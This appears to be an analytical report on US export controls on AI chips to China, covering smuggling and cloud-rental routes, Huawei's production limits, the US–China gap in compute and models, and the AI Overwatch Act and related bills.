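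Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, published in September, compares Chinese and Malaysian records of trade between the two countries. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smugglers hiding shipments from Malaysian customs could explain the gap. But two countries' trade statistics can also disagree for innocent reasons, such as when goods pass through a third country, and the totals do not show which servers contained restricted chips.

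C4ADS (2026), a research organization that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, usually within larger contracts with little-known suppliers. It also traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. Together these are worth less than 1% of the Super Micro purchases. C4ADS counted only chips that public documents mention explicitly, so its findings help identify buyers and routes but are of little use for estimating the total.

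The trade continued in the autumn. In October, a university on an American blacklist with close ties to the Chinese military bought H200s, according to procurement records that AsiaOne described. In November, traders were stockpiling restricted chips because they expected a crackdown. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the committee on December 3 that he believed smuggling was taking place, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026).

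Black-market prices may give a better idea of whether enforcement is working. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported in November that the price of a rack with Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, had surged to $2.8 million. Buyers who pay that much are evidently having trouble getting chips. But the price could also have risen because Chinese developers want more compute, or because of the stockpiling.

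### Purchases by subsidiaries abroad

A Chinese company does not need to smuggle chips if it can legally buy them for its own data center in Malaysia. BIS restricted such purchases on November 17, 2023, a year later than Feith told the committee. It required exporters to get a license before selling advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the buyer was in another country. In *Written Testimony* to a House committee in 2025, Allen said that, as a result, foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies could not legally buy even the H100.

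In the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, BIS then moved this requirement for the strongest chips from the section of its regulations on particular users to the rule's worldwide license requirement. The change seemed harmless because the worldwide requirement would also cover Chinese subsidiaries. Exporters did not have to comply with most of the new rule until May 15, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

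The Trump administration abandoned the Diffusion Rule that same month. At that point, the older restriction on Chinese subsidiaries for the strongest chips existed only in a provision that BIS had said it would not enforce.

BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) addressed the problem a year later, on May 31. BIS argued that the older requirement had never lapsed, because it had stopped enforcing only what the Diffusion Rule added.

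On that reading, anyone who sold Blackwells to a Chinese subsidiary without a license during the year broke the law. The law firm Greenberg Traurig agrees with BIS, and its *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* describes the 2023 requirement as fully in force throughout. Feith thought the government had apparently left a gap. The same view appears in the Bloomberg report quoted in Warren's letter, which named Alibaba as a possible buyer. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes the requirement as still in place but made ambiguous by the rollback.

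BIS has the better argument from the text, because the requirement was still in the regulations and a promise not to enforce a rule does not repeal it. But the bureau had given exporters good reason to think otherwise. In a May 2025 press release, it announced a "rescission" of the whole Diffusion Rule (Holland & Knight, 2026), which an exporter could reasonably take to include everything in it.

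BIS has also been lenient with chips already delivered. Its guidance lets genuine data center operators keep using and servicing them until further notice. According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*, this includes chips that arrived without a valid license. Prosecutors would probably struggle to punish a seller for that year's sales, whichever reading is correct.

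The number of chips involved is uncertain, as is their legality. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* calls the number unclear. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* reports a claim that it is in the hundreds of thousands, and suggests that the loophole could explain a 366% increase in Malaysia's AI chip shipments. Data centers for American and other customers could also explain much of that increase.

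If the claim is correct and most of the chips were Blackwells, this route would rival smuggling in size, because a Blackwell B200 counts as roughly 2.5 H100-equivalents in Epoch's figures. Epoch's smuggling estimate would not include these chips unless someone later moved them to China.

### Remote access

A Chinese developer that rents compute sends its data and code to a foreign data center and gets back a trained model. No chip crosses a border, and the license requirement for buyers headquartered in China does not apply because no Chinese company has bought a chip.

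In one example, reported by the Wall Street Journal and cited by Fortune (2025), Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data. They planned to build AI models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. Malaysia's government said it was checking such reports.

Renting could be the largest of the four routes. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, estimated that Chinese companies might have access to between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. It starts from the roughly 16 million that the main American cloud providers own and allows for what American AI developers rent. These figures are limits on possible use, as cloud providers do not publish actual use. Still, the lower limit is about the same as Epoch's median estimate for all chips smuggled through 2025.

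By August, BIS was mapping how Chinese companies legally rent Nvidia chips abroad, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). The release of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, had drawn attention to the practice.

Chinese companies expected new restrictions. Three unnamed people told Reuters that by November 12 a major Chinese cloud provider was discussing whether to lock in Nvidia capacity overseas, and that smaller developers were considering the same. The companies feared that a scandal involving Huang would help the Remote Access Security Act pass the Senate. According to Downing, Nvidia had given its cloud partners a quota of 51% for non-Chinese customers.

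The rule that BIS issued days later is much stricter than Nvidia's quota. If the quota applies to capacity, Chinese customers could rent up to 4,900 of the H200s in a foreign data center that has 10,000. Under the BIS rule, the data center's suppliers need a license once Chinese customers can use about 760 of them.

Because BIS reaches the service only through the sale of chips, the rule puts more scrutiny on sales to independent data centers abroad, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Morrison Foerster describe several provisions against evasion:

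- An operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading Chinese customers over several sites if the sites share resources and balance work as a single system.
- A data center that starts renting to Chinese companies after it receives the chips can need a license for that change of use.
- Building American chips into a foreign-made server does not take them outside the rule.

The rule probably does not cover one case Feith mentioned, a data center in Ashburn, Virginia. An American cloud company that buys chips for use in the United States does not export them, so the license requirement does not apply. The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department authority over remote access to the chips.

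Enforcement also depends on what the exporter knows. A chipmaker may know which company bought its chips, but it has less reason to know who rents them two years later. BIS asserted in the rule that some earlier data center deals serving Chinese companies had needed licenses, or at least took positions on their legal status that Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable". Operators who thought they were acting legally may therefore have to defend past deals as well as apply for licenses for future ones.

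The bureau also stated that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026). That is relevant to Warren's request for testimony from both Bessent and Lutnick, because Lutnick, the Commerce secretary, may not be able to explain the rule alone.

### Orders placed with foreign chip factories

TSMC and the South Korean company Samsung make chips that other companies design. Feith feared that a Chinese company could have its own AI chip made in one of TSMC's or Samsung's advanced factories, without relying on Nvidia or on China's less capable chipmakers. He told the committee that there "may be" such a loophole, and that it would need an urgent fix if it existed.

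The suspected cause was again the unenforced Diffusion Rule. American controls also cover many chips made abroad, so if exporters could treat the license requirement for Chinese subsidiaries as suspended, a subsidiary in Malaysia might have been able to buy from TSMC as it did from Nvidia. Chris McGuire, an export controls specialist, made this argument when BIS issued its May guidance, according to Tom's Hardware.

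But the factories also had to follow BIS's foundry due diligence rule, which requires them to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data center chip unless they can show otherwise or BIS has cleared the designer. A Chinese company would have had to get its order past that check, perhaps by disguising who designed the chip or what it was for.

BIS tightened this check in its November rule, evidently because it thought the check was too weak. That does not show that Chinese companies had exploited the weakness, and Feith did not name a company, an order or a chip. Of the four routes, this one has the least public evidence.

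## How large the American lead is, and whether export controls preserve it

By late 2026 Nvidia's best AI chip was about seven times as powerful as Huawei's, and Nvidia was on course to produce about 25 times as much compute that year. Yet on one broad index of ability, the best Chinese model was only about three months behind American models. A senator or witness who spoke of "the lead" could have meant any of these gaps. Export controls act directly on chips and only indirectly on models, so much of the dispute over whether they work is about how the gap in chips affects the gap in models.

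### Chip quality

Feith told the committee that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could widen to 17 times by 2027. He cited *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's study for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. McGuire used both companies' 2025 product roadmaps to compare their best chips by total processing performance, the measure BIS uses. Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025, and the ratio rises to 17 for the chips planned for the second half of 2027.

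A newer comparison by Epoch AI falls within Feith's range. Nvidia's B300 can carry out 13.5 quadrillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, 6.75 times the two quadrillion of Huawei's Ascend 950. The Ascend 950 carries out about half as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as Nvidia's four-year-old H100.

The Ascend 950 is also weaker than Huawei's previous chip, the 910C. Epoch attributes this to Huawei changing factories. Many of the 910C's dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, reportedly came from TSMC. The 950 depends much more on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. A large die is more likely to contain a defect, and SMIC's process is less mature, so Huawei shrank each of the chip's two dies from about 665 square millimeters to about 400.

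The figure of 17 is less certain than the others because it compares products that neither company has shipped. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) reports that Huawei presented a faster schedule in September 2026 and now aims for a sevenfold gain over two generations of chips. Nvidia is improving too, so Somala and Bye still expect Huawei to be about four years behind in 2030.

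Nvidia's lead is smaller per dollar than per chip. Epoch assumes a price of about $20,000 for the 950DT, the version of the Ascend 950 with faster memory, and $40,000 for a B300. At those prices, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per dollar falls to about 3.4 times, and memory bandwidth per dollar is the same for both chips. Nvidia's better software probably widens the gap in practice. A Chinese company that could buy as many Ascends as it wanted would be at a real disadvantage but could still compete. The larger problem for Chinese companies is that Huawei cannot make enough of the chips.

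### Production in 2026

Feith took the quantity figures from the Institute for Progress, another think tank. It estimated 2026 production at 6.89 million B300-equivalents for the United States and 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei. Huawei would therefore make 0.9% to 2.3% as much compute as the United States, which Feith rounded to 1% to 2%.

The comparison combines quality and quantity by counting a weak chip as a fraction of a B300. It also sets one Chinese company against the whole American industry, leaving out other Chinese designers' chips. Most of the "American" chips are American companies' designs made in Taiwan, so the lead also depends on Taiwan.

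Other estimates put Huawei's share higher, though still very low.

| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei's output | Huawei's share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Institute for Progress | 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents | 0.9% to 2.3% of American output |
| McGuire, median case | 1 million chips | Under 3% of Nvidia's output |
| McGuire, aggressive case | 2 million chips | About 4% of Nvidia's output |
| Epoch AI, median | 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100-equivalents | Just under 4% of Nvidia's output |

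If one B300 equals about 2.5 H100s, the top of the Institute for Progress range is 400,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of Epoch's median. Feith therefore probably understated Huawei's production by a factor of two or more. His argument still holds, because Epoch also expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100-equivalents. Even at the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals, Huawei's share is at most 6%.

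Huawei's main constraint at the moment is its supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. The United States restricted sales of HBM to China in December 2024, after Huawei had built up a stockpile. Epoch estimates that about 510,000 of the 1.5 million Ascend chips made in 2026 use foreign HBM that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled. Another 750,000 use slower memory instead, and only about 240,000 use HBM made in China.

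Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

*Escape Velocity*, by the technology consultancy Futurum, puts China closer than this, at one generation behind in HBM. Epoch puts it two generations behind, but also expects Chinese memory production to grow quickly, which makes the disagreement less important. In Epoch's model, Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM shrinks from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. By then, Huawei's main constraint would be starting to shift from memory supply to the weakness of its chips.

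China could try to make up for weaker chips by producing more of them. *The $100 Billion Question* (2026), by the semiconductor analysis firm TechInsights, considers whether SMIC could double its capacity while Huawei joined more small dies into each chip. Using small dies gives acceptable yields on an older process. But SMIC fits only about 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, compared with about 224 million for TSMC, and Nvidia is also putting more silicon into each chip. Huawei would have to expand faster than Nvidia just to keep its current share.

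### The compute each country already has

The gap in chips already installed is smaller than the gap in new production. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. That is a ratio of about seven to one. Dan Wang also puts the American advantage at roughly seven times in *America and China*, a November essay for the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at nine times.

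China does better by this measure because much of its stock came from sources other than Huawei's current production, including chips that Nvidia sold legally before each new restriction, Ascends built with TSMC dies, and smuggled chips, which Epoch put at about a third of China's total.

Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia is probably one of China's largest AI data centers, and it has about 7% of the compute of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that the campus holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye used satellite images to estimate the buildings' power capacity from the size and number of their cooling units, then worked out how many chips the buildings probably hold.

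None of these figures includes compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade site's summary of a South China Morning Post report, gives a forecast for this rented compute of about one million H100-equivalents for 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If the 2026 figure is right, Chinese companies can use more compute through foreign clouds than Huawei will produce all year. The forecast dates from October, before BIS restricted such rentals.

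### The gap between models

The best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning their developers publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) so anyone can download and run the models. Most American frontier models are closed, so analysts often use the gap between open and closed models as a stand-in for the gap between the two countries.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each open-weight model with the first public closed model to match its score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China's Moonshot AI, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before December 3. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so China is about three months ahead of the United States in models that anyone can download.

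Other measures, including Epoch AI's index of general ability, give longer gaps. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared models on cybersecurity, where the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and separated those with published questions from those with secret questions.

| Measure | How far open-weight models trail |
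| --- | --- |
| Artificial Analysis index, December 3, 2026 (Raschka) | 3 months |
| Epoch's general index, average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 (Barry) | 6 to 7 months |
| Benchmarks with public questions (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4 to 6 months |
| Benchmarks with private questions (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8 to 10 months |

The difference between scores on public and private questions suggests that the shorter estimates understate the American lead. Developers can train models for a public test, and its questions can also end up in the training data by accident. For demanding work, Wang's estimate of six to nine months is probably closer to the truth than Raschka's estimate of three months.

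All of these comparisons use publicly available models, and Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. If American companies hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies do, the real gap is wider than public indexes can show.

There is only weak evidence that the gap is growing. Epoch AI earlier put the average lag at three months, and its newer figure is four. Raschka's dates show no clear trend: DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and Kimi K3.1 Pro only 64. (The lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro has grown since its release because it increases by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears.)

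### How a large gap in chips can go with a small gap in models

In *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, a post on Interconnects, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, wrote that he was surprised that closed models' advantage in compute had not given them a growing lead. He added that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores. He argues that the long-run outcome depends more on economics than on ability.

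Part of the explanation is that even a very large training run can require only a small share of either country's chips. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations to the government. An H100 can carry out about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If it achieves 40% of that in practice, about 32,000 H100s could complete a 10^26-operation run in 90 days. On paper, Horinger alone has more than twice that capacity.

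Better model designs and training methods also let developers get more ability out of the same compute, which shortens the delay caused by a chip shortage. McGuire puts the growth of frontier training runs at 4.2 times a year. At that rate, a developer with one-seventh of the leader's compute would need about 16 months to match the leader's present runs. If better methods also cut the compute needed for a given ability by three-quarters each year, and both sides learn them at the same time, the delay falls to about eight months, close to Wang's estimate. The calculation is crude, but it shows that a sevenfold gap in compute is compatible with a gap of several months in models.

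Chinese developers have other ways to narrow the gap:

- They use compute from outside Huawei's production, including older Nvidia chips, smuggled chips and rented ones.
- They get more out of limited hardware. Rinehart told the committee that export controls had forced them to squeeze more performance from weaker chips.
- They publish their models, so other companies can supply the compute to run them. A developer that served every user itself would need many more chips.
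- They train on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation, which saves some of the cost of discovering what works.

Of these, only the gain in efficiency is clearly independent of American technology. The gap between models may therefore be small partly because the controls were weak or did not apply in some places, so a small gap alone does not show that controls have failed.

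Parrack argues that the American advantage in compute matters more than a few months of research, partly because developers with more compute can run more experiments at once. A country with nine times the compute of another, and equally good models, can run roughly nine times as many AI workers, whether in laboratories, companies or the military. On this view, the compute advantage will matter more as models take over more of the work, even if Chinese models keep pace on tests.

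### The case that controls preserve the lead

Feith mainly argues that controls work where they deny China something it cannot easily replace. His clearest example is the most advanced lithography machines, which the Netherlands has kept from China since 2019 in coordination with the United States. Huawei's own products are good evidence for this. When Huawei had to rely more on SMIC, its next chip was weaker. A lack of demand, money or engineers cannot explain the decline, since Huawei had made a better chip with TSMC's dies the year before.

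He also pointed to complaints from Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek that they cannot get enough chips. Executives have other reasons to say this, such as excusing a weak product or seeking government help. McGuire also cites more persuasive evidence, a December 2025 technical paper in which DeepSeek named compute as a constraint on its new model.

Smuggling is more ambiguous evidence for export controls than Feith allowed. He called it a sign of "a policy that is biting", and it does show that Chinese companies prefer American chips and will take risks to get them. But if smuggled chips make up a third of China's compute, a lot of chips are also getting past the controls, which supports the complaint that the government has not enforced them.

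Critics reply that controls push China to build its own industry and so destroy the advantage they are meant to protect. Feith answered that China's drive for self-reliance in chips predates the recent restrictions, and that China came to lead in solar panels, batteries, electric vehicles and high-speed rail without comparable American controls. He said loosening the controls would "subsidize" the Chinese industry rather than stop it.

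The answer is only partly convincing. The examples show that Beijing does not need American controls as a reason to support an industry, but the controls may still make a difference. Chinese AI developers had little reason to put up with Huawei's chips and software while they could buy from Nvidia, whatever the government wanted, and the controls gave them one. Epoch estimates that Huawei's production almost doubled, from 800,000 chips in 2025 to 1.5 million in 2026, although it is impossible to tell how much of the growth would have happened without the controls.

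There are also signs of a lasting shift to Chinese hardware. DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a new data center in Inner Mongolia, according to *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart 2026), an article on a small technology news site. That would be half the 950DTs that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. At about half an H100 each, the chips would provide 80,000 H100-equivalents, which is roughly as much compute as Horinger has now but small by American standards.

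McGuire expands on Feith's other argument, that chips sold to China would help its cloud companies compete abroad. American cloud companies were spending about seven times as much on data centers as their Chinese competitors, and McGuire found no large AI data center abroad that a Chinese company owned and ran. McGuire thought the main reason was a shortage of chips.

McGuire also estimated that if Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026, China would acquire more compute that year than it could otherwise make until 2028 or 2029. By his estimate, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance could then each have a data center larger than any in operation in late 2025.

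Sales on that scale never happened. The H200 sales reported by mid-August were less than 1% of the assumed number, so there was little evidence that year of what large exports would do. Chinese companies had apparently been buying Blackwells for sites in Southeast Asia. If so, McGuire's claim that they had no large data centers abroad may already be out of date. Those purchases would support the warning about foreign competition and weaken the claim that controls had prevented it.

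### The case for selling more

Flynn did not ask Congress to drop export controls, but he warned of lost revenue and of foreign suppliers taking over the customers.

The argument about revenue is sound in general but currently weak for Nvidia. China provided 20% to 25% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls, according to McGuire, yet the company has kept growing without it. Nvidia can barely keep up with American demand, so when it cannot sell a chip in China, it can usually sell it elsewhere. Lost Chinese sales will cost Nvidia much more if the boom ends and it has unsold chips. They may already be costly for American companies with fewer other customers.

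Flynn's argument about foreign suppliers depends on whether rivals can replace the supply that export controls cut off. Dutch and Japanese companies can do so for chipmaking equipment, as Feith agreed. For AI chips, Huawei is the obvious alternative inside China, but it cannot make nearly enough to match what Nvidia could sell, so most of the lost supply is not being replaced for now.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that bans leave the Chinese market to Huawei and encourage Chinese developers to build on Huawei's technology. Most AI developers write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on its chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the Chinese alternatives to CUDA as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips when they can get them.

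This supports Nvidia's position more than it may seem to. Software improves when many people use it and report its faults. Each Chinese developer who has to use Ascend chips makes them a little easier for others to use, and what these developers learn will remain if Washington later lifts the controls. Selling H200s to China could slow this process by keeping developers on CUDA.

But better software would not give Huawei more memory or denser transistors. It could also take years to matter, while the compute from three million H200s would be useful immediately. Nvidia's commercial interest in the sales is a reason to ask for evidence that they would keep Chinese developers from switching, though it does not make the company's argument wrong.

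So far such evidence is lacking, partly because Beijing has intervened. After Washington announced that it would allow H200 sales, Beijing let in very few of the chips. This counts against McGuire's claim, made after the announcement, that China's refusal to import chips such as the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better ones. Beijing's terms for admitting H200s suggest that it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. If so, China is buying less from Nvidia partly by choice, loosening American controls will not restore Nvidia's market there, and Huawei will gain customers whether or not Washington loosens them.

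Rinehart described a different drawback of export controls in the appendix to his testimony. He argued that Chinese companies cannot buy enough advanced chips to compete on closed models and scale, so they compete on efficiency, applications and wide distribution. He called publishing their models a "rational response" to scarcity. If he is right, the controls helped create the free Chinese models that now compete with American products around the world.

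Scarcity is probably only one cause. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the focus of Chinese developers to Beijing's policy as well as to constraints on the industry. Amazon released Ergo with open weights although it has far better access to chips. Moonshot still tries to earn money from its models before giving them away. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the company began selling access to the model on October 23 and promised to publish the weights by November 4. A Chinese company that wants foreign customers has good reason to publish its weights even when it has enough chips, because buyers who hesitate to send data to a Chinese server can run the model on their own servers.

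The United States can be far ahead in the number of chips while companies in other countries build their products on Chinese models. Feith himself said that success should include cloud services, models and applications as well as chips. By that standard, the spread of Chinese open models is evidence against the claim that the current policy is succeeding, even if the controls did not cause that spread.

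### Electricity

China has a clear advantage in electric power. Flynn told the committee that China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, more than a third of total US capacity. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that this construction could help China narrow the gap in AI.

For now, China's electricity supply cannot make up for its shortage of chips. Cottier and Bye estimate that the four AI buildings at Horinger can supply their computing equipment with 286 megawatts. China added 1,500 times that much generating capacity in 2024. Much of it was wind and solar, which do not always run at full output, and data centers compete with every other user for power, but electricity is plainly not what keeps Horinger small.

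Plentiful power lets Chinese companies use less efficient chips. Huawei can partly make up for the weakness of each Ascend chip by connecting 384 of them into a single system, compared with 72 chips in Nvidia's standard rack. A company with cheap electricity can more easily afford to run such a system, but it still has to obtain the chips.

The advantage could matter more because of limits on the American electricity supply. If data centers in the United States have to wait for power, some of Nvidia's output will go elsewhere or sit unused, and the lead in installed compute will shrink even though the lead in production does not. Export controls would not shorten the wait for power. Flynn raised the subject because of the risk to the American lead and asked Congress to pay for grid improvements and speed up permits.

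### What would settle the dispute

In *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) describes smuggled chips, rented chips and the outputs of American models as three supports of Chinese AI, which Washington and American developers moved to cut off at the same time in November 2026. He pictures the American lead growing from between three and six months to nine. These moves come close to testing whether Chinese models need American technology to keep up. If Chinese models fall further behind during 2027, especially on private benchmarks, access to American technology was keeping them close, and Feith's view gains support. If the gap stays the same, methods that anyone can learn probably help China more than controls can offset.

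Because the measures came at the same time, it would be unclear whether the loss of chips or the loss of model outputs had caused a wider gap. The gap could also change if American companies released their best models faster or slower, even if nothing changed in China.

Huawei's production would be easier to interpret. Epoch expects it to be around 1% of Nvidia's if Huawei has to rely on Chinese HBM. If Huawei produces well above that in 2027 and there are few signs of smuggled memory, it would mean Chinese suppliers are overcoming the controls sooner than Feith and McGuire expect.

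If Nvidia is right, Chinese developers who learn to use Huawei's Ascend chips will stay with them even when they can legally obtain Nvidia's. Beijing's import policy makes this hard to test inside China. Data centers abroad are a better place to test it, if BIS licenses some of them to keep serving Chinese customers. Developers who still pay to rent Nvidia chips there have not really switched to Ascend.

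Competition in third countries would show most clearly whether Feith or Flynn is right. Both fear that Chinese companies will win AI infrastructure customers in places such as Southeast Asia and the Gulf. Feith warned that the United States would equip its own competitors, as it will have done if those companies run on Nvidia chips. Flynn expects them to run on Huawei's, which would mean the restrictions had done more to protect Huawei's home market than to hold the company back.

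## The bills senators wanted the committee to vote on

At the June hearing, Warren asked Scott to hold a markup that month on three export control bills: the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. Scott avoided the question, and the committee does not appear to have held the markup since. An undated Newsquawk alert, *US Senate Banking Committee is weighing a markup of export control legislation*, relayed a report that the committee was considering a markup but had not decided.

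Supporters instead sought to add the bills to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century, so lawmakers often attach other bills to it. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), drawing on Bloomberg, reported that Scott agreed to the addition on December 3. The three bills are therefore close to passage, but congressional leaders had not released the final text as of December 5, so the details could still change.

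In his testimony, Feith recommended these three bills and three others, each meant to close a different gap.

| Gap | Bill | Main measure | In the defense package Scott approved? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips sold directly to Chinese companies | AI Overwatch Act | Ban on the strongest chips, notice to Congress before other sales | Yes |
| Smuggled chips | Chip Security Act | Location tracking or inventory checks | Yes |
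| Chipmaking machines from allied countries | MATCH Act | Deadline for allies to match American controls | Yes |
| Rented compute | Remote Access Security Act | Export control powers over cloud access | Language on the same subject, within the AI Overwatch Act |
| Copied AI models | Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Identifying foreign copiers and warning developers | Not among the three bills |
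| Chinese machines in subsidized American factories | Chip EQUIP Act | Limits on what those factories may use | Not among the three bills |

### The AI Overwatch Act

BIS can change its policy on chip sales without asking Congress, as it did with the H20 and the H200. The AI Overwatch Act would put some limits into law and give Congress notice of the sales it still allows. Jim Banks introduced the Senate version, S. 4456, on April 30. Warren joined him, along with Republicans Tom Cotton and Pete Ricketts and Democrats Jeanne Shaheen and Catherine Cortez Masto.

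U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) applies to chips designed or marketed for data centers and uses the same measure of processing power as BIS, total processing performance (TPP). A chip is "covered" if its TPP is at least 4,800. Some weaker chips are also covered if they are dense enough or have fast memory or connections. A chip like the H20 would be covered under the memory test.

BIS would have to refuse every license for a "restricted" chip, which is a covered chip with a TPP of 21,000 or more. That includes Nvidia's Blackwell data center chips. Any chip that first went on sale after January 1, 2026 is also restricted if its TPP is at least 4,800, less than a third of the H200's. This would stop Nvidia from designing another weakened chip for China. One odd result is that a Chinese company could still hope to buy an H200 but not a newer chip with half its power.

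For an H200, the bill as introduced would work like this:

1. When the bill becomes law, every existing license to sell covered chips to Chinese companies ends.
2. BIS refuses all new applications within one business day. This continues until two weeks after the Commerce Department gives Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy".
3. BIS can then consider sales of covered chips that are not restricted. At least 30 days before it approves one, it sends the application and proposed license to the Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee, with the quantity, the buyer and the conditions.
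4. BIS certifies that the buyer does not and will not support China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities. It also certifies that the sale will not harm American supply, national security or the American lead in installed compute.
5. BIS may issue the license once the waiting period is over. The period doubles to 60 days for applications sent to Congress between July 10 and September 7, which covers the August recess.

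The rules apply to any buyer whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in China, wherever the buyer is. They would therefore resolve, for the future, the dispute over whether Chinese subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia need a license.

Warren said the bill "would ban the export of advanced AI chips to China", according to the Senate Banking Committee's transcript of the hearing. That is accurate for Blackwells, but for H200s the bill sets a temporary ban followed by a review. The temporary ban could last a long time because the subsection ordering the strategy gives the Commerce Department no deadline.

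The required certifications also make the bill stricter than it first appears. BIS would have to certify that a sale would not harm the American advantage over China in total installed computing power. Almost any large sale would reduce that advantage at least slightly by adding to China's total, so an official who read the requirement literally could hardly approve one. Warren's word "ban" was a simplification of the bill she had sponsored, but it was a fair guess at the bill's effect.

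It fits the later version less well. The certifications described in *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, July 2026) are much closer to the conditions BIS already places on H200 sales. Exports must not undermine American supply, divert factory capacity, break existing rules on users or give unauthorized parties remote access. The release does not mention the compute lead, the cancellation of existing licenses or the temporary refusal of new ones.

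Negotiators also cut the ban on the strongest chips from two years to 18 months, according to a Punchbowl News article that the Office of Sen. Jim Banks reposted as *Tech* (2026). The two years probably refer to a provision in the original text that would have stopped BIS from changing the thresholds until 24 months after it delivered the strategy.

If Trump signs the bill in late December 2026, an 18-month ban would expire around June 2028, when he will still have more than half a year in office. The original lock would have lasted until at least the end of 2028, almost the end of his term. The six months matter because once the ban expires, the administration could again decide whether to grant Blackwell licenses, though BIS could keep refusing them.

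Besides requiring notice, the House version would give Congress 30 days to review a proposed license and let it block the license by enacting a joint resolution of disapproval. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, compares this to the process that has applied to arms sales since 1976. The version in the defense package also has a 30-day window for blocking licenses, according to Faisal.

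Such a resolution needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. In 2019 Congress passed three of them against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and Trump vetoed all three. Congress could therefore rarely stop a chip sale the president wanted. The notice could still make a difference, because the two committees would learn the buyer and quantity before the chips left.

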